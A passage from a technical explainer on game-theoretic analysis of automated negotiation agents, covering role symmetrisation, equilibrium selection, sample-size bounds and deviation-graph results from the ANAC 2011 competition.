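Toughness pays the seller better than the buyer. Against a soft opponent, a hard seller earns 0.8 and a hard buyer earns 0.6. Averaging over the two roles gives the usual kind of table, with the row agent's payoff in each cell:

| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
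| Hard | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Soft | 0.35 | 0.50 |

For example, Hard earns (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70 against Soft. Neither agent is a best response to itself, so the symmetric equilibrium is mixed. If the opponent plays Hard with probability *p*, Hard earns 0.10*p* + 0.70(1 − *p*) and Soft earns 0.35*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 4/9, and both players then earn about 0.433.

Against an opponent who plays Hard four times in nine, a seller earns 0.489 with Hard and 0.411 with Soft, while a buyer earns 0.378 with Hard and 0.456 with Soft. The seller therefore does better with Hard and the buyer with Soft, each by 0.078. These differences cancel when payoffs are averaged over the two roles, so the two strategies look equally good.

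An agent that behaves differently in each role can take advantage of this. Add Tough Seller, which is hard when it sells and soft when it buys, and Tough Buyer, which does the reverse:

| | Hard | Soft | Tough Seller | Tough Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Soft | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Tough Seller | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Tough Buyer | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

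The old mixture of Hard and Soft is no longer an equilibrium, because Tough Seller earns 0.472 against it. Tough Seller is a best response to itself, so both players choosing it is a pure symmetric equilibrium. Each earns 0.8 as seller and 0.4 as buyer, or 0.6 on average, which is well above 0.433.

The problem therefore comes less from the averaging than from the list of agents. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) describes an older technique, role-based symmetrisation, in which chance assigns the roles and a strategy specifies what to do in each. The paper compares this to chess, where a good player must be able to play both white and black. With two behaviours and two roles, the technique requires all four agents in the larger table, because the smaller table forces a player to behave the same way in both roles.

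Competition entries don't have quite this problem, because an entry sees its utility function and may already bargain differently as a buyer and as a seller. But a player could still combine one team's selling behaviour with another team's buying behaviour. Eight entries make 64 combinations, and the analyst can compute their payoffs from the existing session records. If one player sells with *x* and buys with *y*, and its opponent sells with *x′* and buys with *y′*, the first player's payoff is ½ × [*F*(*x*, *y′*) + *G*(*y*, *x′*)], with the seller as the first role. If no combination earns more against the claimed equilibrium, the analyst can be more confident in that equilibrium.

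### Choosing among several equilibria

When a symmetric game has several equilibria, an analyst could choose which one to report in two steps. The first is to consider only the symmetric equilibria. Li and Wellman write that analysts generally prefer symmetric solutions "absent any basis for breaking symmetry". If two players are in identical positions, they have no basis for deciding which of them should give way. The second step is to choose the symmetric equilibrium with the highest payoff. All players earn the same in a symmetric equilibrium, so they rank these equilibria in the same order and should all want that one.

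In a negotiation, however, players can use their roles to break symmetry. Each player in the example knows whether it is the seller or the buyer, so the two can coordinate on "the seller is hard, the buyer gives way" without communicating. The Tough Seller strategy follows this rule. If the analyst averages over roles and lists only Hard and Soft, the players can't use their roles to coordinate, and the symmetric equilibrium is poor because both sides are sometimes hard at once.

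The agreement on the best equilibrium also depends on averaging payoffs over the two roles. The larger table has two pure symmetric equilibria, Tough Seller and Tough Buyer, with average payoffs of 0.60 and 0.45, so anyone who expects to buy and sell equally often prefers Tough Seller. But the buyer earns 0.4 under Tough Seller and 0.6 under Tough Buyer, so a firm that only buys would prefer Tough Buyer.

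Even players who do alternate between roles may have reason to avoid the equilibrium with the highest payoff. In another invented table, a cooperative agent earns 0.75 against itself but only 0.10 against a cautious agent, while the cautious agent earns 0.55 against either. There is one equilibrium in which both players choose the cooperative agent and another in which both choose the cautious one. The cooperative equilibrium has the higher payoff, but the cooperative agent is worth the risk only if a player is at least 69 per cent sure that the opponent will choose it too. Two firms that choose their software independently and have never dealt with each other are unlikely to be that sure.

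Li and Wellman instead select the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a mixture spreads its probability, because they want to test each algorithm against a varied set of rational opponents. In the Hard and Soft example, the larger table has mixed equilibria besides the two pure ones. In these, players are hard 25 per cent of the time as sellers and 60 per cent of the time as buyers. The rule selects the most even of them, which uses Hard 15 per cent of the time, Soft 30 per cent, Tough Seller 10 per cent and Tough Buyer 45 per cent. Its payoff is about 0.43, less than that of either pure equilibrium. This mixture could make a reasonable panel of test opponents, but it would be a poor recommendation to two firms choosing their software.

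Choosing the equilibrium with the highest symmetric payoff is sensible when players alternate between roles, cannot choose a different agent for each role, and can expect each other to reason in the same way. Otherwise, it is safer to report all the equilibria found, with the payoff for each role.

### When players keep their roles

The dealer never buys espresso machines from cafés, so the assumption that a player takes both roles equally often is false for it, as it is for most retailers, employers and landlords. Using the averaged table could lead such a player to choose the wrong agent. In the Hard and Soft example, suppose the seller expects buyers to be hard half the time. Soft scores higher in the averaged table, by 0.425 to 0.40, but Hard scores higher on the seller's own payoffs, by 0.45 to 0.40. The averaged table gives the wrong choice for a seller whenever the buyer's probability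 of being hard is between 4/9 and 0.6, and for a buyer whenever the seller's probability of being hard is between 0.25 and 4/9.

A firm that buys and sells equally often, such as a used-car dealer, satisfies the assumption, but it knows before each session whether it is buying or selling. If it can choose its agent then, it has no reason to want one that is good on average across both roles. The averaged table suits a player who must commit to one agent before learning its role, such as a competition entrant.

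For everyone else, the simplest remedy is to keep a separate payoff table for each role, which game theorists call a bimatrix game. The analyst runs the same sessions as before but doesn't average the payoffs over roles. The two sides can have different lists of agents, and the solution specifies which agent each side should use. The Hard and Soft example has three equilibria: a hard seller with a soft buyer, a soft seller with a hard buyer, and a mixed one in which the seller is hard 25 per cent of the time and the buyer 60 per cent. The two sides behave differently in all three, so an analyst who looked only for a common strategy would find no equilibrium.

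A market with several buyers and several sellers can be treated as partly symmetric. In what Wellman and colleagues call a role-symmetric game, players are interchangeable within a role but not across roles. With four sellers, four buyers and eight agents to choose from, there are 330 ways to distribute the agents among the sellers and 330 among the buyers, which makes 108,900 profiles, compared with 6,435 in a fully symmetric game. If a player's score is its average over separate two-party sessions with everyone on the other side, the analyst can calculate the scores for all 108,900 profiles from the two pairwise tables.

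Analysts can separate scenarios in the same way as roles. A firm that negotiates only energy contracts has little use for an average that includes cars and laptops. If the same profile is an equilibrium in every scenario, it is also an equilibrium of the averaged game, because a player who can't gain in any scenario can't gain on average. But an equilibrium of the averaged game may not be an equilibrium in every scenario, since a loss in one scenario can offset a gain in another, as it did with the two roles. With separate tables, however, each payoff depends on fewer sessions.

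### Splitting an asymmetric game into two symmetric ones

Having two payoff tables makes replicator dynamics harder to study, because sellers and buyers become separate populations and every change in one affects which strategies do well in the other. Tuyls and colleagues examine each table on its own by treating it as a symmetric game in which both players have that table's payoffs. They proved that, if both sides' mixed strategies give positive probability to the same set of strategies, the pair is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when each mixed strategy is a symmetric equilibrium of the game built from the other side's table.

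The crossover follows from how mixed equilibria work. A seller will randomise only if the buyer's mixture makes the seller's options equally good, so the buyer's mixture has to come from the seller's payoffs. In the Hard and Soft example, the symmetric equilibrium of the seller's table is to be hard 60 per cent of the time, which is how often the buyer is hard in the original game. For the buyer's table the figure is 25 per cent, which is how often the seller is hard.

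This finds the mixed equilibrium but misses the two pure ones, because in those the seller and the buyer behave differently, which violates the condition of equal sets. Tuyls and colleagues solve this by reordering one side's strategies. If the buyer's list starts with Soft instead of Hard, then a hard seller and a soft buyer both use the first strategy on their lists, and both pure equilibria can be found from the two tables. An analyst has to try every ordering to find all the equilibria, and even then the method is complete only for games in which both sides always mix over equally many strategies in equilibrium, which excludes some special cases with ties. If one side has fewer strategies, the analyst can pad its list with a dummy strategy that always has a low payoff.

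The number of possible orderings grows from two with two agents to 40,320 with eight. For competition entries, giving both payoff tables to a standard solver such as Gambit is probably easier than using the decomposition. The decomposition is more useful for seeing how behaviour could evolve, since a triangular diagram can show the dynamics of each table when there are three strategies.

### Whether utilities from different roles can be averaged

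Averaging over roles also assumes that a utility of 0.1 is worth as much to a buyer as to a seller, which the usual scaling from 0 to 1 does not ensure. In the café's negotiation, the €200 between the highest and the lowest price is worth 0.4 to the café and 0.8 to the dealer. A utility of 0.1 therefore corresponds to €50 for the café and €25 for the dealer.

Nash equilibrium normally does not depend on such differences. If the analyst doubles all the buyer's payoffs, or adds a constant to them, the buyer's best responses stay the same, and so do the equilibria of a game with two tables. In the averaged table, doubling them gives the buyer's role more weight. If the buyer's payoffs in the Hard and Soft example are multiplied by *c*, the symmetric equilibrium of the two-agent table plays Hard with probability

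(0.3 + 0.1*c*) / (0.5 + 0.4*c*)

The probability is 4/9 when *c* = 1 and 5/13, or about 0.38, when *c* = 2, the ratio in the café's negotiation. It falls from 0.6 towards 0.25 as *c* goes from zero towards infinity, so an arbitrary choice of scale can change the equilibrium substantially.

The 2026 competition rules score each side's gain over its reservation value, which replaces one choice of scale with another. When both reservation values are 0.3, the rules divide each side's gain by 0.7. If the dealer's reservation value rises to 0.5, its divisor falls to 0.5, and each unit of the dealer's utility counts 1.4 times as much as a unit of the café's.

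A firm that takes both roles can avoid the problem by measuring its results on a common scale, such as profit in euros, before averaging them. All the results belong to the same firm, so it does not need to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. In a competition, the scaled utilities are points and the rules define an entrant's score as their average, so the averaged table measures what the entrant is trying to maximise. A firm that uses the same table to decide what to buy first has to check whether those points are worth the same to it in both roles.

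## How many matches are enough

Splitting a payoff table by role or by scenario leaves fewer sessions to average for each payoff. Because the number of sessions is limited, each payoff differs somewhat from the true payoff, which is the average the same two agents would reach over an unlimited number of sessions. These errors affect an equilibrium more than they affect a tournament ranking.

### Why an equilibrium takes more data than a score

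Suppose 19 agents meet in every pairing, including self-play, and each of the 361 payoffs is an average over 100 sessions. If single-session results have a standard deviation of 0.3, each payoff has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 0.3/√100 = 0.03. A tournament score averages a whole row of 19 payoffs, or 1,900 sessions, so its standard error is only about 0.007.

A best response is also the largest entry in a column, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose one agent earns 0.60 against itself, and each of the other 18 would earn 0.57 against it. Both players choosing that agent is then a pure equilibrium. But with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.03, the highest of the 18 other estimates averages about 0.625, and the true best response has the highest estimate in only about 24 per cent of tables. In the rest, the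 analyst sees a profitable deviation that doesn't exist. With 1,600 sessions per payoff, the true best response has the highest estimate 97 per cent of the time.

Sampling error can also produce spurious equilibria, which the true game does not have. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games, each with three bidders and three bidding strategies, and looked for approximate pure equilibria among each game's 27 strategy profiles. With 100 samples per profile, many of the equilibria they found were spurious. These gradually disappeared as the number of samples rose to 1,000.

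### A guarantee for the whole table

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved that if every estimated payoff is within *e* of the truth, an equilibrium of the table has a true regret of at most 2*e*. The proof is short. Let *u* be the true payoff and *û* the estimate, and suppose that *a* is a best response to *b* in the table. Then for any other agent *a′*,

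*u*(*a′*, *b*) ≤ *û*(*a′*, *b*) + *e* ≤ *û*(*a*, *b*) + *e* ≤ *u*(*a*, *b*) + 2*e*

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because *a* has the highest estimate in the column. Switching from *a* to *a′* therefore gains at most 2*e*. The same argument covers mixed equilibria, because averaging the estimated payoffs cannot push the error above *e*.

The same bound holds in the other direction, so a true equilibrium has an estimated regret of at most 2*e*. If an analyst lists every profile with an estimated regret of up to 2*e*, the list will include every true equilibrium, and no profile on it will have a true regret above 4*e*.

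Hoeffding's inequality connects *e* to the number of sessions. For *m* independent payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is more than *e* away from the true value is at most 2 × exp(−2*me*²). The probability that this happens in at least one of *n*² cells is at most *n*² times as large. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the number of sessions each cell needs for 95 per cent confidence in the whole table:

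*m* = ln(2*n*² / 0.05) / (2*e*²)

With 19 agents, the logarithm is about 9.58. An *e* of 0.01, which limits the regret to 0.02, therefore requires about 47,900 independent sessions per cell. Each session gives a payoff for both agents, so the 190 pairings, including self-play, require about 9.1 million sessions. At three minutes each, these would take 52 years on one computer. With 2,500 sessions per cell, *e* is about 0.044, and the regret is guaranteed only to be at most 0.088.

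Halving *e* takes four times as many sessions. The number of agents affects the sessions needed per cell much less. With eight agents in the table and an *e* of 0.01, each cell still needs about 39,200 sessions.

### Why the guarantee is loose

The bound of 2*e* allows for the worst case, in which the estimate for the equilibrium agent is too high by *e* and the estimate for the best deviation is too low by *e*. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the largest possible variance for values between 0 and 1, which is 0.25 and occurs only if half the sessions end at 0 and half at 1.

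Bennett's inequality uses the actual variance *v* instead. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the requirement becomes

*m* = 2 × ln(2*n*² / 0.05) × [1/(3*e*) + *v*/*e*²]

If no cell has a standard deviation above 0.2, *v* is at most 0.04, and an *e* of 0.01 needs about 8,300 sessions per cell instead of 47,900. Analysts rarely know the variance beforehand, but they can use a version of the inequality that estimates it from the same sessions and requires somewhat more of them. Even these bounds can overstate the number of sessions needed. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) reports experiments in which the algorithms often learned equilibria from fewer samples than the theory required.

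The guarantee is also looser than necessary because it covers cells that don't affect the result. Whether both players choosing IlPadrino is an equilibrium depends only on IlPadrino's column, so CrazyAgent's payoff against RandomAgent is irrelevant. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) proves a bound that weights each error by the probability that the opponent uses that column in the equilibrium. Suppose the opponent uses one agent 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. If the payoffs in those two columns are accurate to 0.01 and 0.03, the regret is at most 2 × (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.03) = 0.032. If other columns are accurate only to 0.10, the ordinary bound is 0.20. In three synthetic games, the weighted bounds were four to six times tighter than the ordinary one.

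An analyst can't get the same benefit by applying Hoeffding's inequality to just the relevant cells, because the same noisy data determined which cells are relevant. *Position* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning benchmarks, raises this problem for any score that uses equilibrium weights. An analyst can avoid it by fixing the candidate equilibrium and then running fresh sessions to check it.

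### Testing each deviation

A statistical test of each deviation needs fewer sessions than a guarantee for the whole table. Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of results have the same variance. To test a switch from *a* to *a′* when the other player uses *a*, the analyst computes

*t* = [*û*(*a*, *a*) − *û*(*a′*, *a*)] / √(*s*₁²/*m*₁ + *s*₂²/*m*₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of payoffs, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of independent sessions. Suppose *a* averages 0.62 in self-play with a standard deviation of 0.20, *a′* averages 0.59 against *a* with a standard deviation of 0.25, and both figures come from 400 sessions. Then *t* is 1.87 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. In other words, if *a′* were really as good as *a*, a lead this large for *a* would appear about 3 per cent of the time.

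With 19 agents there are 18 such tests, and whether they need correction depends on the claim. If all the agents did equally well and the tests were independent, an analyst looking for any profitable deviation at the 5 per cent level would find a false one about 60 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/18, or about 0.003.

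Confirming an equilibrium is different because all 18 deviations must be significantly worse. For an agent picked in advance, a 5 per cent threshold per test is enough. The claim is wrong only if some deviation is at least as good as staying, and that deviation would have at most a 5 per cent chance of appearing significantly worse. However, an analyst who tries all 19 agents and reports whichever one passes should divide the threshold by 19.

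With that stricter threshold, the test needs about 1,500 sessions per cell for an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true difference of 0.03 in the example. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 21,300 to confirm a difference of that size. The smaller number relies on treating averages as normally distributed. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) points out that the central limit theorem, which justifies this approximation, guarantees nothing for a finite sample. The approximation is probably good with hundreds of sessions, but less so if an agent nearly always fails to reach a deal and occasionally gets a very good one.

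### Bootstrapping the regret

Testing agents one by one is awkward for a mixed equilibrium, because the agents in the mixture earn the same in the table by construction and there is no point in testing whether those estimates differ. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the regret directly. A program randomly draws the same number of sessions from those already played, with replacement, and builds a new table from them. It then computes the regret of the original equilibrium in the new table, and repeats this many times.

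Wellman and colleagues showed this on an auction game with two bidders and two strategies, simple enough to work out the true payoffs. They estimated a payoff table from 20 samples per profile and found its only symmetric equilibrium. In 50 resampled tables, that equilibrium had a median regret of 0.16, and 95 per cent of the values were at most 0.72. The equilibrium's true regret was 0.01. A bound based on Bennett's inequality gave an *e* of about 5.63 for the same data, so it guaranteed only that the regret was below about 11.3.

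The bootstrap estimate was conservative in that case, partly because an equilibrium has zero regret in the original table and resampling cannot lower it. But *Position* warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, although they work well in many practical settings. Wellman and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Bryce Wiedenbeck and others in which bootstrapped regret often closely matched true regret.

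The resampling should follow the structure of the data. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language-model agents in games, draws 500 resamples separately within each ordered pair of agents, because an agent's position in the pair can determine its seat, colour or role. A negotiation analyst should likewise resample the sessions in which an agent buys separately from those in which it sells, and should keep the two payoffs from each session together, since a deal that is good for one side is often bad for the other.

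### Stopping early on bad choices

Ruling out a clearly bad choice doesn't require precise payoff estimates. In de Jonge's table, IlPadrino earns at least 0.57 more against itself than any other agent earns against it, which is conclusive once the error bound *e* on each payoff is below 0.285. By Hoeffding's inequality, allowing for ten looks at the data, that takes about 54 sessions per cell, compared with about 43,800 for an *e* of 0.01.

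Progressive sampling automates this. The algorithm runs simulations in rounds, recalculates each payoff's margin of error after every round, and stops sampling payoffs that are accurate enough or belong to choices with clearly high regret. It has to divide the permitted error probability among the planned rounds, because repeated checking would otherwise eventually produce a false result by chance.

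Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, tested the effect of dropping high-regret choices in random two-player zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player and noise that varied across the cells of the payoff table. They compared this with an algorithm that kept simulating each payoff until its estimate was accurate enough. When the target error was small, pruning reduced the number of simulations by more than 50 per cent in a search for pure equilibria and by more than 40 per cent in a search that also covered mixed ones.

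They also found a flaw in an earlier version of the method. In their counterexample, one option is worth 2 and the other 1, and the target error is 0.2. The algorithm drops the poorer option early, with a rough estimate of 1.45, and later estimates the better one at 1.8. The poorer option then appears to have a regret of only 0.35, low enough to count as an approximate equilibrium, but its true regret is 1. The new versions avoid this by sampling such options longer before dropping them. An analyst who manually stops sampling an option early should likewise treat its estimated payoff as rough.

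Lanier and colleagues predict some payoffs instead of simulating them. Their program uses most of its simulation budget on cells that are uncertain and likely to matter to the equilibrium, and a model trained on earlier results fills in the rest. On their synthetic games, it found equilibria with lower regret than progressive sampling or minimum-regret-first search with the same budget. At such small budgets, progressive sampling couldn't rule out any profiles. But they built the method for growing lists of strategies, where old results help predict new ones. On a fixed list, which is what a competition provides, minimum-regret-first search did better at low budgets.

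### When sessions are not independent evidence

All these calculations assume independent observations, and whether sessions count as independent depends on the claim. If a firm always negotiates the same ten standard contracts, it only needs results for those ten scenarios, and more sessions in each will make its payoff estimates more accurate. If it wants to know how an agent will do in new scenarios, 250 sessions about one contract mostly repeat the same evidence.

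With *S* scenarios and *R* sessions in each, the standard error for a new scenario of the same kind is

√(*b*²/*S* + *w*²/(*S* × *R*))

where *b* is the standard deviation of the agent's true average from one scenario to another, and *w* is the standard deviation between sessions within a scenario. If *b* is 0.15 and *w* is 0.20, then 250 sessions in each of ten scenarios give a standard error of 0.048. Treating the 2,500 sessions as independent would give 0.005, nearly ten times too small. Even unlimited sessions in the same ten scenarios would only bring the standard error down to 0.047, but 2,500 different scenarios with one session each would bring it down to 0.005.

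The Hoeffding figures change even more. With 2,500 independent sessions per cell, *e* was 0.044 for 19 agents. If the ten scenarios are the independent observations instead, *e* is 0.69, which rules out almost nothing. The sessions behind the 2026 leaderboard also come from only eight scenarios. P-values for an equilibrium, such as those from the 2022 competition, depend on whether the calculation counted sessions or scenarios, so this is worth checking.

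Randomly generated scenarios solve this problem if each observation uses a new one. They also make it harder for designers to tune an agent to known scenarios. The results apply to whatever the generator produces, so someone still has to judge whether its scenarios resemble real negotiations. Random scenarios also add variation. In the example above, the standard deviation of a single result rises from 0.20 to 0.25, so reaching a given standard error takes about 56 per cent more sessions than with a fixed scenario.

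### Replaying a scenario with the roles swapped

Part of that extra variation comes from the roles, and the analyst can remove it by having each pair of agents replay every scenario with the roles swapped, as in the 2011 competition. Suppose the better role raises an agent's payoff by 0.2, the worse one lowers it by 0.2, and everything else adds a standard deviation of 0.1. With randomly assigned roles, a single result has a variance of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. When the agent plays both roles, the role effects cancel, and the average of the two results has a variance of 0.1²/2 = 0.005. Two sessions with swapped roles are as informative as ten with random roles. For claims about new scenarios, however, the two sessions count as one observation because they share a scenario.

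Swapping roles doesn't remove the variation between easy and hard scenarios, such as the car and energy scenarios of 2011. To compare *a* and *a′* as replies to the same opponent, it helps to run both in the same scenarios and take the difference between their results in each. If both do well in the easy scenarios and badly in the hard ones, most of that variation cancels out. A paired t-test is then the right test, since Welch's test assumes that the two sets of results are independent.

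If the agents have already played in different scenarios, the analyst can still adjust for luck with a control variate, a measured quantity that correlates with the payoff and has a known average. Wellman and colleagues describe its use in the Trading Agent Competition's supply chain game, where one sample took seven hours of processor time and customer demand strongly affected profits. Correcting each result for unusually high or low demand reduced the simulation needed by up to 50 per cent. In negotiation, the control variate could be the degree of conflict between the two utility functions, since the analyst can calculate it for every scenario the generator produces.

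## Early competition data: would entrants switch strategy?

Baarslag and colleagues asked whether any of the eight finalists of ANAC 2011 would have gained by switching to a rival's agent. Based on the payoffs they published, seven would have, and the best switch for each was to Gahboninho, the runner-up. Even the team behind the winner, HardHeaded, could have raised its score from 0.749 to 0.759.

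HardHeaded concedes slowly, on a schedule fixed in advance. Among deals worth about the same to itself, it offers the one its opponent seems to prefer. Gahboninho first concedes slightly, to a utility of about 0.9, and estimates from the replies how willing the opponent is to concede. It then concedes almost nothing if the opponent is yielding, but concedes more to a tougher one to avoid ending without a deal. IAMhaggler2011, which came third, predicts the opponent's future concessions and aims to settle when the discounted value of the deal should be highest. Nice Tit-for-Tat reciprocates its opponent's concessions. AgentK2 is the 2010 winner, entered again.

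The table gives the payoffs among these five, averaged over the eight scenarios of the final. Bold marks the best response among all eight finalists. The best response to HardHeaded is TheNegotiator, which earns 0.651 but is not in the table.

| | Gahboninho | HardHeaded | IAMhaggler2011 | Nice Tit-for-Tat | AgentK2 | Tournament score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gahboninho | 0.713 | 0.574 | 0.912 | 0.728 | **0.744** | 0.740 |
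| HardHeaded | 0.706 | 0.576 | **0.913** | 0.764 | 0.732 | 0.749 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.634 | 0.611 | 0.776 | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.686 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | **0.716** | 0.642 | 0.836 | 0.634 | 0.683 | 0.678 |
| AgentK2 | 0.633 | 0.556 | 0.860 | **0.793** | 0.710 | 0.681 |

HardHeaded won largely because self-play didn't count. All the finalists did badly against HardHeaded, including HardHeaded itself. Gahboninho earned only 0.574 against it, and that score did count. If self-play had counted, Gahboninho would have finished first with 0.736 and HardHeaded second with 0.727.

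### What counts as a reason to switch

To see where repeated switching would lead, Baarslag and colleagues drew deviation graphs. Each node is a profile, and an arrow runs from one profile to another if a single player would gain by switching strategy. When several players could gain, only the one with the most to gain switches, and it chooses its best alternative. A profile without an outgoing arrow is a pure equilibrium.

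An arrow also requires a statistically significant gain. *Practical Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation in Complex Environments* (Williams, 2012), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, used Welch's t-test to check this. The rule stops noise from creating arrows, but a profile can count as an equilibrium simply because 30 repetitions were too few to detect a small gain from deviating.

### Two players: a cycle instead of an equilibrium

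With two players and eight agents, Baarslag and colleagues found an outgoing arrow from every one of the 36 distinct profiles. No pair of agents was stable. Instead, every path ended in the same three profiles:

| Current profile | Who switches | Gain | Next profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gahboninho, Nice Tit-for-Tat | Gahboninho's player, to AgentK2 | 0.065 | AgentK2, Nice Tit-for-Tat |
| AgentK2, Nice Tit-for-Tat | Nice Tit-for-Tat's player, to Gahboninho | 0.061 | AgentK2, Gahboninho |
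| AgentK2, Gahboninho | AgentK2's player, to Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.083 | Gahboninho, Nice Tit-for-Tat |

This is a best-reply cycle, a set of profiles in which best switches lead from one profile to another but never out of the set. Baarslag and colleagues use "stable set" for either a pure equilibrium or a best-reply cycle. The basin of attraction of a stable set is the share of all profiles from which the arrows lead to it, which here is 100 per cent. HardHeaded, the tournament winner, does not appear in the cycle.

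In each of these three profiles, some player can gain at least 0.061 by switching strategy, so "stable" overstates how close they are to equilibrium. The profile where both players choose Gahboninho is much closer, since the best deviation from it, to Nice Tit-for-Tat, gains only 0.716 − 0.713 = 0.003. A deviation graph doesn't show this difference, because gains of 0.003 and 0.083 look the same in it as long as both are significant.

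### Is there a good reason to ignore mixed equilibria?

The two-player game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses Gahboninho about 97 per cent of the time and Nice Tit-for-Tat about 3 per cent. Both agents then earn 0.713 on average, and the best alternative, HardHeaded, earns 0.708. Baarslag and colleagues left such equilibria out because risk-averse people would want a predictable representative.

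That reason is weak here. Both agents earn the same on average, so randomising between them adds little risk to that of the negotiation itself. The agents are already unpredictable, since Gahboninho and AgentK2 both pick offers at random from those above a target utility. The same equilibrium can also describe a population in which 97 per cent of firms always use Gahboninho and 3 per cent always use Nice Tit-for-Tat, so no firm has to randomise.

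Risk aversion might still matter if one agent's results varied much more than another's. But it would then belong in the utility functions, where it would affect pure equilibria as well.

### Eight players

The second and third set-ups have eight players, as in the final. In the second, Baarslag and colleagues limited the choice to the top three agents, which gives 45 distinct profiles, and in the third they allowed all eight, which gives 6,435.

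| Set-up | Stable set | Basin of attraction | HardHeaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, eight agents | Cycle of three profiles | 100% | Absent |
| Eight players, top three agents | All eight use Gahboninho | 92% | Absent |
| | Six use HardHeaded, two use IAMhaggler2011 | 8% | In the majority |
| Eight players, eight agents | Seven use Gahboninho, one uses Nice Tit-for-Tat | 37% | Absent |
| | Best-reply cycle | 63% | Present, with the top score |

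With three agents to choose from, there are two equilibria. In one, all eight players use Gahboninho and earn 0.713 each. In the other, some use HardHeaded and earn 0.672 each, while the rest use IAMhaggler2011 and earn 0.635 each. Every player is worse off in the second equilibrium, but none can earn more by switching strategy alone.

The equilibrium with six HardHeaded players disappears once players can also choose the other five finalists, because a player who switched from HardHeaded to Nice Tit-for-Tat would then score 0.697 instead of 0.672. The equilibrium existed only because the analysis had left out the agents that do comparatively well against HardHeaded.

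On the longer list, Gahboninho remains the most common strategy, with seven copies to one Nice Tit-for-Tat. That share is close to its 97 per cent in the two-player mixed equilibrium, so the two games agree better than their deviation graphs suggest. However, a Gahboninho player who switched to HardHeaded would lose less than 0.001, too small a difference to establish with 30 repetitions.

In the cycle, which attracts most of the profiles, players using HardHeaded always have the highest score. But that doesn't give other players a reason to switch to it, because each additional HardHeaded player lowers the scores of the existing ones.

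### How much does a basin's size mean?

Baarslag and colleagues regard an agent as robust if it appears in a stable set with a large basin. They suppose that entrants start with an arbitrary mix of agents and, over repeated tournaments, switch to whichever agents would have served them better. If every player is equally likely to start with any agent, the size of the basin approximates the chance of ending up in that stable set.

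Some profiles are more likely than others, so Williams weights each profile by the number of ways it can arise. For example, if eight players choose among three agents at random, a split of three, three and two is 560 times as likely as all eight choosing one particular agent.

Small differences in payoff can still change which stable set a path reaches. Suppose the eight entrants in the actual final switch strategy whenever doing so raises their payoff, however slightly. On the published payoffs, the players with ValueModelAgent, BRAMAgent, IAMhaggler2011 and AgentK2 switch to Gahboninho, in that order. TheNegotiator's player is next, and would gain 0.0429 by switching to HardHeaded or 0.0424 by switching to Gahboninho. If it chooses Gahboninho, the HardHeaded player also switches to Gahboninho, and the process stops at the equilibrium. If it chooses HardHeaded, the process enters a best-reply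 cycle. The difference of 0.0004 that decides between these outcomes is smaller than the possible rounding error in the published payoffs.

A basin's size also depends on agents that appear in no stable set. Williams repeated the analysis with ANAC 2012 agents in heavily discounted scenarios and found two equilibria, one in which everybody used IAMhaggler2012 and one in which everybody used CUHKAgent. The equilibria were the same whether the third available agent was AgentLG or TheNegotiator Reloaded, but the IAMhaggler2012 equilibrium had 92 per cent of the profiles in its basin with AgentLG and 53 per cent with TheNegotiator Reloaded. Basin size is probably best read as a rough guide, and differences like 37 against 63 per cent should not settle a choice between agents.

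### Different scenarios, different equilibria

All these results come from payoffs averaged over eight scenarios. Baarslag and colleagues also analysed two of the scenarios separately, with eight players and all eight agents.

In the Energy scenario, an electricity distributor and a large customer negotiate how much the customer will cut its consumption in each of eight time slots. It is the largest of the eight scenarios, and the two sides' interests are strongly opposed, so at least one has to concede a lot to reach a deal. Neither HardHeaded nor ValueModelAgent ever reaches a deal with a copy of itself there. The only pure equilibrium has seven Gahboninho players and one HardHeaded player, and every other profile leads to it.

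The Energy game resembles the earlier example of the hardliner and the conceder. The lone HardHeaded player wins the tournament in this equilibrium, but an entrant who switched from Gahboninho to HardHeaded would earn less.

In the Grocery scenario, two housemates with different tastes choose five products, and there are only 1,600 possible deals. Their interests are less opposed, and a deal can give them an average utility of 0.867. But most deals are far from efficient: one side could gain a lot without the other losing anything. The agents therefore have to search for the good ones. Delay also mildly reduces the value of a deal, with a discount factor of 0.806.

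The only pure equilibrium here is for all eight players to use IAMhaggler2011, and 54 per cent of profiles lead to it. The other 46 per cent lead to a cycle among tougher agents. Baarslag and colleagues explain the split by suggesting that IAMhaggler2011, BRAMAgent and Nice Tit-for-Tat search more widely and find deals that suit both sides, which the tougher agents may miss. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing how an agent searches.

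The Grocery tournament scores would have led to a different conclusion. ValueModelAgent scored highest, at 0.765, and IAMhaggler2011 was fourth, at 0.726. Gahboninho, the most robust agent on average, came last, at 0.668.

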